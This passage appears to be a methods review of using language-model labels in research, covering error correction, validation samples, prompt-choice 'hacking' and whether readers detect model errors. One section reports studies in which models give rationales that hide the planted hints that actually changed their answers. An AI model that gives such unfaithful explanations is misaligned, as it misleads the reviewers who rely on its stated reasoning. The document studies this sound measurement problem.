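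Kotte's audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the abortion set has only 280 tweets from one platform. The models also differ in too many ways for the audit to show that their training in acceptable behaviour caused the errors, and the error rates can't be assumed to hold for larger models. But a gap of 20 or 40 points is too large to be sampling noise. The direction of error also differed between models doing the same task, so assuming that models generally overcount or generally undercount would not have corrected the estimates.

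### A false gap between two groups

The same formula shows how large a false link between money trouble and mental illness can become. Suppose a second group of 10,000 people has the same true prevalence of 10%, but more of them have lost jobs or homes, so the model produces more false alarms and its specificity falls to 90%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
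| True cases labelled yes | 850 | 850 |
| Other records labelled yes | 450 | 900 |
| Observed prevalence | 13% | 17.5% |

The analyst sees a gap of 4.5 points between groups that don't actually differ. With 10,000 records in each group, the gap will be statistically significant on any ordinary test.

An expert could not discover this from any single rationale. A wrong yes comes with the same kind of sentence, about debt and drinking, in both groups. The groups differ in how often the mistake occurs, and she can learn that only by counting errors in each.

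Errors that occur equally often in both groups instead shrink real differences, so the same model's errors can create a false association and hide a real one in the same paper. When the error rates are equal, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. This factor is 0.8 for the first group's error rates, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.

If a team knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, it could solve the formula for p. Borrowing them from elsewhere is risky. Correcting the second group's 17.5% with the first group's error rates gives 15.6%, still far from the true 10%.

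### The correction

A safer method is to measure the model's average error directly, on records from the file under study. Experts label a validation sample, a random sample of cases used to measure and correct the model's error. Then

corrected estimate = mean of the model's labels over all cases + mean of (expert label − model label) in the validation sample

With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, each false alarm in the sample counts as −1, each missed case as +1, and each agreement as 0. In a typical validation sample of 500 from the first group, experts would find about 23 false alarms and 8 missed cases. These sum to −15, and dividing by 500 gives a correction of −3 percentage points, which lowers the model's estimate from 13% to 10%.

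In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general framework that also covers medians and regression coefficients. They acknowledge that for a simple mean, it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Its main advantage is that it needs no assumption about the model's accuracy. Whether the model overcounts by 3 points or by 30, researchers can estimate the overcount from the validation sample and subtract it, leaving only sampling error.

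Accuracy matters for precision instead. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate, is

√(variance of (expert label − model label) / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of cases the model labelled. In the example the two variances are 0.0591 and 0.1131, so with 500 expert labels and 10,000 model labels the standard error is about 1.1 points. If the team threw the model's labels away and used the 500 expert labels alone, it would be about 1.3 points. The 95% interval narrows from about ±2.6 points to ±2.2.

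That is a small gain from labelling 10,000 records by machine, equal to having about 700 expert labels instead of 500. The plain formula can even make the estimate less precise, because it gives the model's labels full weight however noisy they are. When the true prevalence is only 2%, 500 expert labels alone have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and adding the model's labels raises it to about 1.0. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's labels. In the 10% example, the best weight is about 0.6, and the standard error falls to just under 1 point, equal to having about 970 expert labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that models are seldom equally accurate on every kind of case, so adding more of their predictions can still worsen an estimate.

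Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reached a related method, design-based supervised learning, from the needs of social scientists who run regressions on coded text. They give each record a corrected value to use in place of its label:

corrected value = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is a prediction of the expert's label from the model's label and anything else known about the record. Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if the expert labelled the record and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the record is picked for the expert. For a record the expert has not labelled, the corrected value is the prediction. For a record the expert has labelled, the formula adds the difference between the expert's label and the prediction, scaled up to represent the records the expert did not label.

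If ĝ is the model's label and the team samples 500 of 10,000 records, then π is 0.05 and each disagreement counts twenty times. A false alarm gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a missed case gets 20. These values make no sense for any one person, but over the whole file they add up to 1,300 + 20 × (8 − 23) = 1,000, which is again 10%. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression on them, for instance to see whether unemployment and mental illness are associated.

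In one test, Egami and colleagues used Flan-UL2, an open model from before 2024, on public datasets with 100 expert labels each. On the misinformation task, the model was 77.6% accurate, and its uncorrected prevalence estimate was off by 9 percentage points. Its nominal 95% interval contained the true prevalence in 0.6% of repetitions, compared with 96.2% after the correction. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On tasks where the model was close to guessing, the correction still gave valid intervals but hardly improved on the 100 labels alone. These results are a good reason to reject a suggestion Egami and colleagues quote from earlier work, that 70% accuracy may be enough to use model labels directly in aggregate analyses.

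*From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) takes up the same problem for causes of death that language models predict from verbal autopsies.

### What the correction assumes

Researchers must choose the validation sample at random, giving every record a known, nonzero chance of selection. They can sample some kinds of record more heavily as long as they adjust for this with weights afterwards. They can't let the expert check whatever looks interesting, or only the labels that are easy to verify.

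Checking only the yes labels makes the estimate too low if the model missed any cases. Teams may want to do this because those labels come with a passage to look up. In the first group, an expert who did so would find that about 35% of the yes labels were false and would cut the count from 1,300 cases to 850. The estimate would fall from 13% to 8.5%, which leaves out the 150 cases the model missed.

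The validation records must also come from the same population as the other records, and researchers must use the same model and prompt to label both. A sample from 2015 can't correct labels for 2019 if police changed how they wrote reports in between. Egami and colleagues limit their method to collections that researchers have in full from the start, and to text-derived variables used as outcomes.

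The model's predictions must also be independent of the validation data. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), if researchers use the same observations to train and correct the predictor, its errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. Few health researchers train a language model, but many rewrite a prompt until the model's answers agree with a set of expert labels. The same problem presumably arises if they then use that set for the correction. Using separate sets of labels to improve the prompt and make the correction avoids this problem.

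A comparison of groups needs a separate validation sample and correction for each group. If a team pooled its samples from the two groups above, it would find an average error of 5.25 points and subtract that from both, leaving the false gap of 4.5 points unchanged. With 500 labels in each group and separate corrections, the expected gap is zero, but its margin of error is about ±3.6 points, so the study could easily miss a real gap smaller than that.

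### When the expert's labels are wrong too

The correction measures how much the model's labels differ from the expert's. If the expert sees the model's answers before labeling the validation records, anchoring reduces that difference. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises this concern about annotators who review a model's plausible suggestions, and later evidence shows how much this happens in practice.

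Suppose she accepts half of the model's errors in the first group. Across the whole file, this would mean accepting 225 of the 450 false alarms and 75 of the 150 misses. Her labels would give a prevalence of 11.5%, so the measured error would be −1.5 points instead of −3, and the corrected estimate would also be 11.5%. In general, the share of errors she accepts is the share of the bias that remains. If she also accepted half of the errors in the second group, the corrected estimate there would be 13.75%, and the false gap between the groups would still be 2.25 points.

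The published result would also look more precise than one based on unanchored labels. An anchored expert disagrees with the model less often, so the differences between their labels vary less, and the 95% interval shrinks from about ±2.2 points to ±1.7. Collecting more anchored labels narrows the interval further, and with 2,000 it runs from about 10.5% to 12.5% and excludes the true value.

For this reason the validation sample needs independent review, which is much more affordable for 500 records than for 10,000.

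Even then, any mistakes the expert shares with the model will bias the estimate in the same way. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain in many clinical evaluations, and calls using human judgement as the gold standard a pragmatic choice rather than "a settled fact".

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial remedy that resembles the way many projects already work. The model labels every case, two ordinary coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator decides the labels for a random part of that sample. Researchers use the adjudicated cases to correct for errors in the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct for the model's errors. The adjudicator can spend most of her time on cases where the coders disagreed, but she must also review some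 where they agreed, since two coders can make the same mistake.

In simulations and in a test on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, when the coders' labels carried useful information. But Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever label the adjudication procedure would assign, so if that procedure applies the codebook wrongly, the estimate will converge on a value that reflects the mistake.

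### How many records to check

Finding no errors in a sample puts an upper limit on the model's plausible error rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero, as teams sometimes conclude. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives approximately 3/n. So with no errors in 100 records, the error rate could still be up to about 3%. With none in 300, it could be up to about 1%, or 100 wrong labels in a file of 10,000.

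For missed cases, n is the number of true cases in the sample. If only 30 of the 300 records with no errors found were true cases, the model could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases. The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only 60% of them, finding no errors in 300 records is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%.

Advice on sample sizes varies a lot, partly because it serves different aims. Kotte suggests that 50–100 labels can show whether a model would change a study's main claim. That many labels would reveal errors like those in his audit, but would not reliably reveal the 3-point error in the death reports, because even with 100 labels the measured bias has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

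*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends measuring accuracy to within one percentage point. For a model that is about 96% accurate on 10,000 records, the standard formula requires nearly 1,300 labels. But accuracy alone isn't enough to correct a prevalence estimate, because it combines false positives and false negatives.

Precision depends mostly on how many records the expert labels, and hardly at all on what share of the corpus they make up. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes expert labels for 5–10% of a corpus as typically sufficient for the correction, but a percentage seems the wrong way to set the number. Five per cent of 10,000 records is 500, while 5% of 600 interviews is 30, which would leave a standard error of over 4 points in an example like this one.

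Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a better basis for planning. Their rule of thumb is that a model reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between its labels and the expert's. They show how to compute R² from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. For the first group of death reports, R² is about 0.51, so the expert would need to label about half as many reports with the model as without it.

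The remaining half can still be a lot of work. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between the two groups, with prevalence near 10% in both. It would need about 1,570 expert labels per group if it used those alone, or about 950, by their formulas, if it also used the model's labels and a tuned correction. A team that can pay for only 100 expert labels per group should probably not claim to have compared the groups, even if the model has labelled many thousands of records.

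These calculations require a rough estimate of the model's error rates before the main validation begins, so they depend on a pilot. A small pilot will give a poor estimate of R², and the plan will be as inaccurate as that estimate.

### When researchers can choose the model and the prompt

The error rates above are for one model with one prompt. Researchers usually try several models and prompts, and each combination has its own sensitivity and specificity, so each would give a different prevalence and a different gap between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these differences affect scientific conclusions. "Hacking" refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant, but their term also includes honest mistakes.

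The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as marking the political position of manifesto sentences, and had 18 models do them with several prompts each. The models ranged from one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Gemma to GPT-4o, and all have since been superseded. They produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran every test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed.

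Conclusions based on model labels were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the comparisons that showed no significant difference in the human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant in the human labels, 32% were no longer significant with GPT-4o's labels and another 4% reversed direction. The 31% figure gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference, so it is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are false.

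Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt, and the finished paper would show only one reasonable model and one reasonable prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of the comparisons that had none. In 68% of the comparisons with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Even when they allowed only the seven best models, the chance of producing a false difference was about 70%.

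Models with high accuracy led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, but on one task a model scored 96% on F1, a common accuracy measure, and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict which tasks were prone to wrong conclusions. Conclusions were least reliable when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

The exact percentages warrant caution. The team judged a conclusion correct if it matched the result of a significance test on the human labels, but the labelled datasets are samples, some with only a few hundred texts. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion, although little has changed. The team also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and limited the models to very short answers with no room for reasoning. Newer models would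 probably do better, but a more accurate model can still have different error rates in different groups, which is enough to produce a false gap between them.

When researchers used 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. It was 30–38% when they used model labels without correction, either alone or mixed with human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, as did a related method that sends experts the records the model is most likely to get wrong. But both methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize collecting expert labels over working on the model.

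This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the expert labels it uses. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also reported more favourable results, with prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning generally beating the same number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did worse on one misinformation dataset, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Part of the explanation may be that the guarantees hold for large samples, and 100 labels spread over two groups and a rare category is a small sample. In addition, when R² is low the possible gain is small, and an unstable estimate of the correction can easily cancel it.

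Both studies indicate that uncorrected model labels are unsafe for testing hypotheses because they can produce false positives, and that a random sample of expert labels makes the test valid, with or without the model. The sample also limits what a researcher can gain by choosing among prompts. Without correction, each combination of model and prompt has its own bias, and she can choose the one that gives the result she wants. After a valid correction, every combination estimates the same figure, so she could exploit only the sampling noise, and registering the model and prompt in advance would remove most of that opportunity.

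## Whether written explanations help readers find errors

A validation sample can show that 8% of a model's labels are wrong, but not which unchecked labels to change. To correct individual records, a reviewer needs some sign of where the errors are. The model's rationale is the obvious place to look, because it usually comes with the label and takes seconds to read. It can help only if it contains some trace of the error and the reader notices it. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, the first by auditing rationales and the second by showing them to people.

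### The hint test for faithfulness

Researchers commonly test whether a rationale is faithful by trying to influence the model's answer and checking whether the rationale mentions that influence. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt differed. The researchers count the rationale for the second answer as faithful if it mentions the hint, and as unfaithful if it argues for the new answer on other grounds without mentioning the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose rationales mention the hint.

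A team coding death reports could run the same test by adding the line "previous coder: yes" to a prompt that had produced a "no". If the label changed to "yes" and the rationale cited only the man's debts and drinking, the rationale would be unfaithful.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. It tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. In one version, the team arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The team read 426 rationales that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

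Later models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, can still leave out information they used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

These scores come from puzzles and exam questions with planted hints. Neither team tested the coding of hospital notes or interview transcripts, so the percentages can't be applied to that work. The test also doesn't measure whether an answer is right, since a model can give a faithful rationale for a wrong label.

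In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither had a real advantage. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to an older extraction program. When the models saw swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases.

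Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations also changed when the verdict did not, by an average of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to accept, because by their formula anything above 0.5 means that the two explanations point in opposite directions, which seems unlikely for two defences of the same choice. As a remedy, they made each model write notes with quotations first, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Reversals after the true labels appeared fell to 5–22%. The study has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, but a team that wants a rationale to reflect the record could, with little effort, try asking for the quotations before the label.

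An unfaithful rationale might still help a reviewer. If rationales for wrong labels look different from rationales for right ones, she can use that difference to find errors without knowing how the model works.

### An audit of vaccine posts

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Praschk, Fischill-Neudeck and colleagues (2026) audited the rationales that OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave when classifying posts on X as positive, negative or neutral about Covid vaccination. The posts dated from November 2020 to January 2021. Three people had labelled each one, and the majority decided the label. The researchers ran the models in May and June 2025 on the 3,060 posts still available from the original collection of 4,341.

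At their best settings, o4-mini was right on 81.9% of the posts and Gemini on 79.9%. For the audit of rationales, the team switched o4-mini to its highest reasoning effort because that setting returned more rationales, though its accuracy fell to 81.0%. Gemini returned a rationale for every post, but even at the new setting o4-mini returned none for 1,079 posts (35%), so a reviewer who relied on its rationales would have had nothing to read for those posts.

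Both companies' systems return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the audit can't show whether a flaw came from the reasoning or the summary. The gap in availability may also partly reflect how each company built its service. But a reviewer sees the same summaries, so their flaws matter to her whatever the cause.

The two models made many of the same mistakes. Both returned a rationale for 1,981 posts, and both were wrong on 295 of these. In 262 of the 295 (88.8%), they chose the same wrong label. If each model had picked evenly and independently between the two wrong labels, they would have matched about half the time. Most of the shared mistakes were on neutral posts, where both models labelled 102 posts positive and 57 negative.

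The popular shortcut of sending an expert only the cases on which two models disagree can miss errors that the models share. On the 1,981 posts, the models gave the same label 1,674 times, and 262 of those labels (15.7%) were wrong. The expert would not have seen any of them. The models' average error rate across all the posts was about 22%, so the labels they agreed on were only somewhat more accurate. Some of the 262 may not be errors, because the original labels came from a majority vote, and the study that produced them did not report how often the labellers agreed or what their qualifications were.

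The models also mislabelled more posts as negative than they missed, so their labels would have overstated how common negative posts were. People had labelled 30.1% of the posts as negative. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the share would be about 33% with o4-mini's labels at its best setting and about 36% with Gemini's.

Praschk and colleagues read all 295 cases with the post, the human label and both models' output side by side, and sorted the failures in the rationales into 23 types. Some rationales contained a detailed analysis of the post but came with a label that contradicted it. In others, the model treated criticism of the government's handling of vaccination as opposition to the vaccine, or took sarcasm literally. The researchers add that detailed, nuanced-sounding language could make rationales with either kind of failure look reliable.

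If the rationale contradicts the label, a reviewer can see the problem without opening the post, and a simple program might find it too. But if the model has mistaken the target of the criticism, the rationale may still be coherent, and she has to read the post to find the error. When posts are only a few dozen words long, she might as well read them first.

The sorting was only moderately reliable. A second coder, who had helped develop the categories but did not see the first coder's decisions, agreed with 81.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44. The coders often disagreed about what was wrong with a rationale even though they were from the same team and had written rules and the right answer, and a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer has a harder job.

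The audit covered only posts that both models mislabeled, so it can't show how often the same flaws appear in rationales for correct labels. A flaw that is equally common in rationales for correct and incorrect labels wouldn't help readers find errors.

### Wording as a warning sign

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) found a usable difference between the rationales that models gave for right and wrong labels. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled transcripts of mathematics lessons for six teaching moves, such as restating a pupil's answer or pressing for reasons. Trained educators had already coded the lessons. The researchers collected 30,300 labels with short rationales, turned each rationale into a list of word frequencies, and trained a program on 80% of these lists to predict whether the label was right.

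Without access to the lessons, the best version of the program was correct on 81.1% of the remaining labels and had an F1 score of 0.83. Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and more words about thinking. They were also longer for most of the moves. Rationales for right labels contained slightly more words like "because" (0.18 against 0.12 per 100 words).

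Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedging as the models expressing their own uncertainty. That may be true in general, but their example is poor. The teacher in it rephrases a pupil's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", so the "might" is part of the pupil's idea, not the model's judgement about the label.

The most informative words suggest a simpler explanation. The coding scheme separates restating, where the teacher repeats a pupil's words exactly, from revoicing, where she changes them. In rationales for "restating" labels, the word "verbatim" predicted a right label, while "rephrase" and "clarify" predicted a wrong one. In one rationale for a wrong label, the model wrote that the teacher repeated a key part while "changing the words". As in the death report, the model described the event correctly but broke the coding rule, and a reader who knows the codebook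 could catch that from the rationale alone.

The program did much worse where the codebook requires interpretation. Separate detectors for each move reached an F1 of 0.86 for pressing for accuracy, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting pupils to respond to each other's ideas. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were also easier to spot from their rationales than errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspect that wrong rationales will look more like right ones as models write better.

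The detector's published precision, recall and accuracy together imply that either 46% or 54% of the models' labels were wrong, far more than a health team would tolerate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the recall of 85.4% refers to wrong labels caught or right labels kept. If it refers to wrong labels caught, the detector caught 85% of the errors and falsely flagged 24% of the right labels. If it refers to right labels kept, those rates were 76% and 15%. If a model got 80 of 1,000 labels wrong, a detector with those rates would flag roughly 200 to 290 labels, including 61 to 68 of the errors.

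The detector could still save a great deal of reading, but it needed over 24,000 rationales whose labels the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Few projects have anything close to that. It could find only false positives, because the prompt asked for a rationale only when the model reported a teaching move. When the model missed one, there was no text to examine.

The vaccine audit and the classroom study are compatible. Rationales for wrong labels can contain detectable signs of error, especially where the model's description breaks an explicit rule. They can also be fluent and coherent but wrong about the source. Neither study tested whether an ordinary reader notices these signs of error.

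### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 crowd workers could detect errors in a model's reasoning. Each worker saw one everyday moral situation, presented as a picture and a short text, with the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V had written the original reasoning, and two annotators had confirmed that it was sound. The researchers left some of it unchanged and damaged the rest by either removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

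| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text and check an invented detail against the picture, but a missing step is harder to notice because nothing on the page shows it. Since 15.5% of readers reported an error even in sound reasoning, the 39.4% who reported one when a step was missing probably include some who didn't notice the gap. The researchers acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating, so readers who accepted the reasoning were not necessarily careless.

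Readers who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did, with average trust ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Readers who noticed the error gave an average rating of 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error, but the experiment can't show which caused the other.

Wording also affected how often readers reported errors. When the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for a hedged version. These averages seem to include explanations with sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The changes in wording hardly affected readers' trust.

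In a 2026 revision of the paper, the team gave the same reasoning to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and missing steps were again the hardest errors to detect. A model caught 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt listed the possible kinds of error. When asked specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Nobody has shown that human reviewers respond to instructions in the same way, but this would be easy to test by adding the question "What in the record is missing from this explanation?" to a review form.

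Park and colleagues also examined model reasoning that had not been deliberately damaged. The most common fault was a missing step, which was also the fault readers noticed least. GPT-5.2 classified roughly 56–68% of the cases as missing a step, and human annotators confirmed its classifications on a subset.

### Persuasion without discrimination

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge whether an answer is right, which is a different task from spotting a flaw in the reasoning. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school and knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but rarely enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25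 people to each of five conditions.

| What readers saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

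Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which is a modest improvement in judgement. False trust, which the researchers measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%.

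Readers judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against the answer, and the researchers recommend this format. But each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and the 7-point improvement over showing the answer alone is about one standard error. The result is promising but needs a larger trial.

The readers' ratings of the explanations are perhaps more useful to anyone designing a review. Readers rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind of explanation, although a separate model had written it after the fact. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers right, but only 55.8% of those judgements were correct. A reviewer's report that an explanation helped is therefore weak evidence that it improved her judgement.

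The exam-takers mostly could not have known the answers, but *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions that nearly everyone can answer, such as where a person without a car might listen to the radio in private. The study took 100 questions from two sets, one about social situations and one about general common sense, and paired each question's accepted answer with one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how likely the answers were, on a five-point scale.

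Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of accepted answers by more than a point. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but slightly lowered those of accepted answers. The researchers suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone takes the trouble to argue for it.

For a reviewer, the important quantity is the gap between right and wrong answers, since a reader who rates them alike can't separate them. Subtracting the published averages gives these gaps:

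| What readers saw | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Argument for the answer | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Argument against it | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Both arguments | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap, including the two-sided kind that looked best on the exam problems. The comparison is less reliable than a randomised one because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants. Palta and colleagues also measured shifts in opinion rather than decisions about whether to accept an answer, and most people probably still preferred the right answer. Even so, arguments that contained no new evidence shifted people's opinions on questions where they needed no help.

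### When explanations did help

The clearest benefit comes from a study of logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. All four groups of 20 students saw the model's answers, and three of the groups also saw additional material.

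| What students saw | Followed the model when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and only the group that received them did better than the model's own 60%. A correction required a student to reject the model's answer and choose the right one, so this is a stricter measure than a detection rate. Students still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The groups were small, and the paper prints the same test statistic for corrections and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error, but the difference in overall accuracy is large.

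The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 100 students, those who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate among the groups with AI help. Students who saw the probabilities that another model assigned to each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

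In a smaller study of the puzzles, 27 students answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation or heat map. Their confidence rose only at the last step. With results like these, an expert review that measured only confidence would show an improvement even though accuracy had not risen.

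### Why the experiments disagree

The tasks differed greatly in how readers could check an explanation. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so readers can compare an explanation of why an option fails directly with the passage. With the visual puzzles, the student had to turn the words back into shapes and count them, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. The exam-takers could follow an argument about chemistry without being able to tell whether its premises were true. This broadly fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

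The explanations also differed in what they covered. For the LSAT questions, the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on every answer option, and the students saw its text unedited, so they could read something about the right option even when the model had chosen another. For the puzzles, the prompt asked only for the logic behind the best choice. Cohen and colleagues did not vary coverage separately, so its contribution is unknown, but it may explain much of the difference in results. This fits the results for the exam problems, where readers accepted the most wrong answers with a one-sided argument and the fewest with arguments on both sides.

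Finally, the experiments measured improvement from different starting points. LSAT students who saw only the model's answer began close to guessing, with fewer than half of the questions right, so almost any relevant text could help them. People answering common-sense questions began with good judgement and had more room to decline, which may be why even two-sided arguments made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

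The experiments compared an explanation with a bare answer, with sound reasoning or with no argument. None compared reading an explanation with spending the same time reading the record, which is the comparison a research team most needs when deciding how to use an expert's time. An explanation could be more useful than a bare answer and still be a worse use of the expert's time than reading the record.

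### From lay readers to experts

A review plan should not use the percentages themselves, because competent experts would do better than the exam-takers. Even with arguments on both sides, the exam-takers rejected 32% of the right answers. In a file of 1,000 labels, 80 of them wrong, reviewers with the same rates would reject about 42 wrong labels and 297 right ones.

Experts who have the knowledge a task requires can verify more, and some rationales become as easy for them to check as the comments on the LSAT options. In the exam study, participants who said they knew the answer at once were right in 80.0% of their judgements with no explanation, 79.2% with a summary of the reasoning, and less often in the other conditions. These figures seem to rest on very few judgements, but they show no sign that explanations add much for people who can already check the answer.

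Expertise may also protect people less than they expect. In the common-sense experiment, the arguments shifted the ratings even though almost every participant was competent to judge the answers. But rating an everyday scenario for a small payment is very different from signing off a research dataset. The trials with doctors described next test this directly.

In other ways, the experiments were easier than real review. Between 40% and 75% of the answers or explanations were faulty, while a useful research model may be wrong on only 5% or 10% of records. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Participants also judged between one and 16 items rather than several hundred. Park's readers were asked directly about errors, and the exam-takers and students earned money for being right.

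An expert will probably still outperform these readers, but only on errors that her knowledge lets her recognise without opening the record.

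## Trials with doctors who were shown wrong answers

Doctors know far more about diagnosis than the exam-takers knew about physics, so they should find it easier to notice when a model's advice is wrong. Several research teams have tested this by giving doctors written patient cases (vignettes) and advice that contained errors.

### A trial in Pakistan

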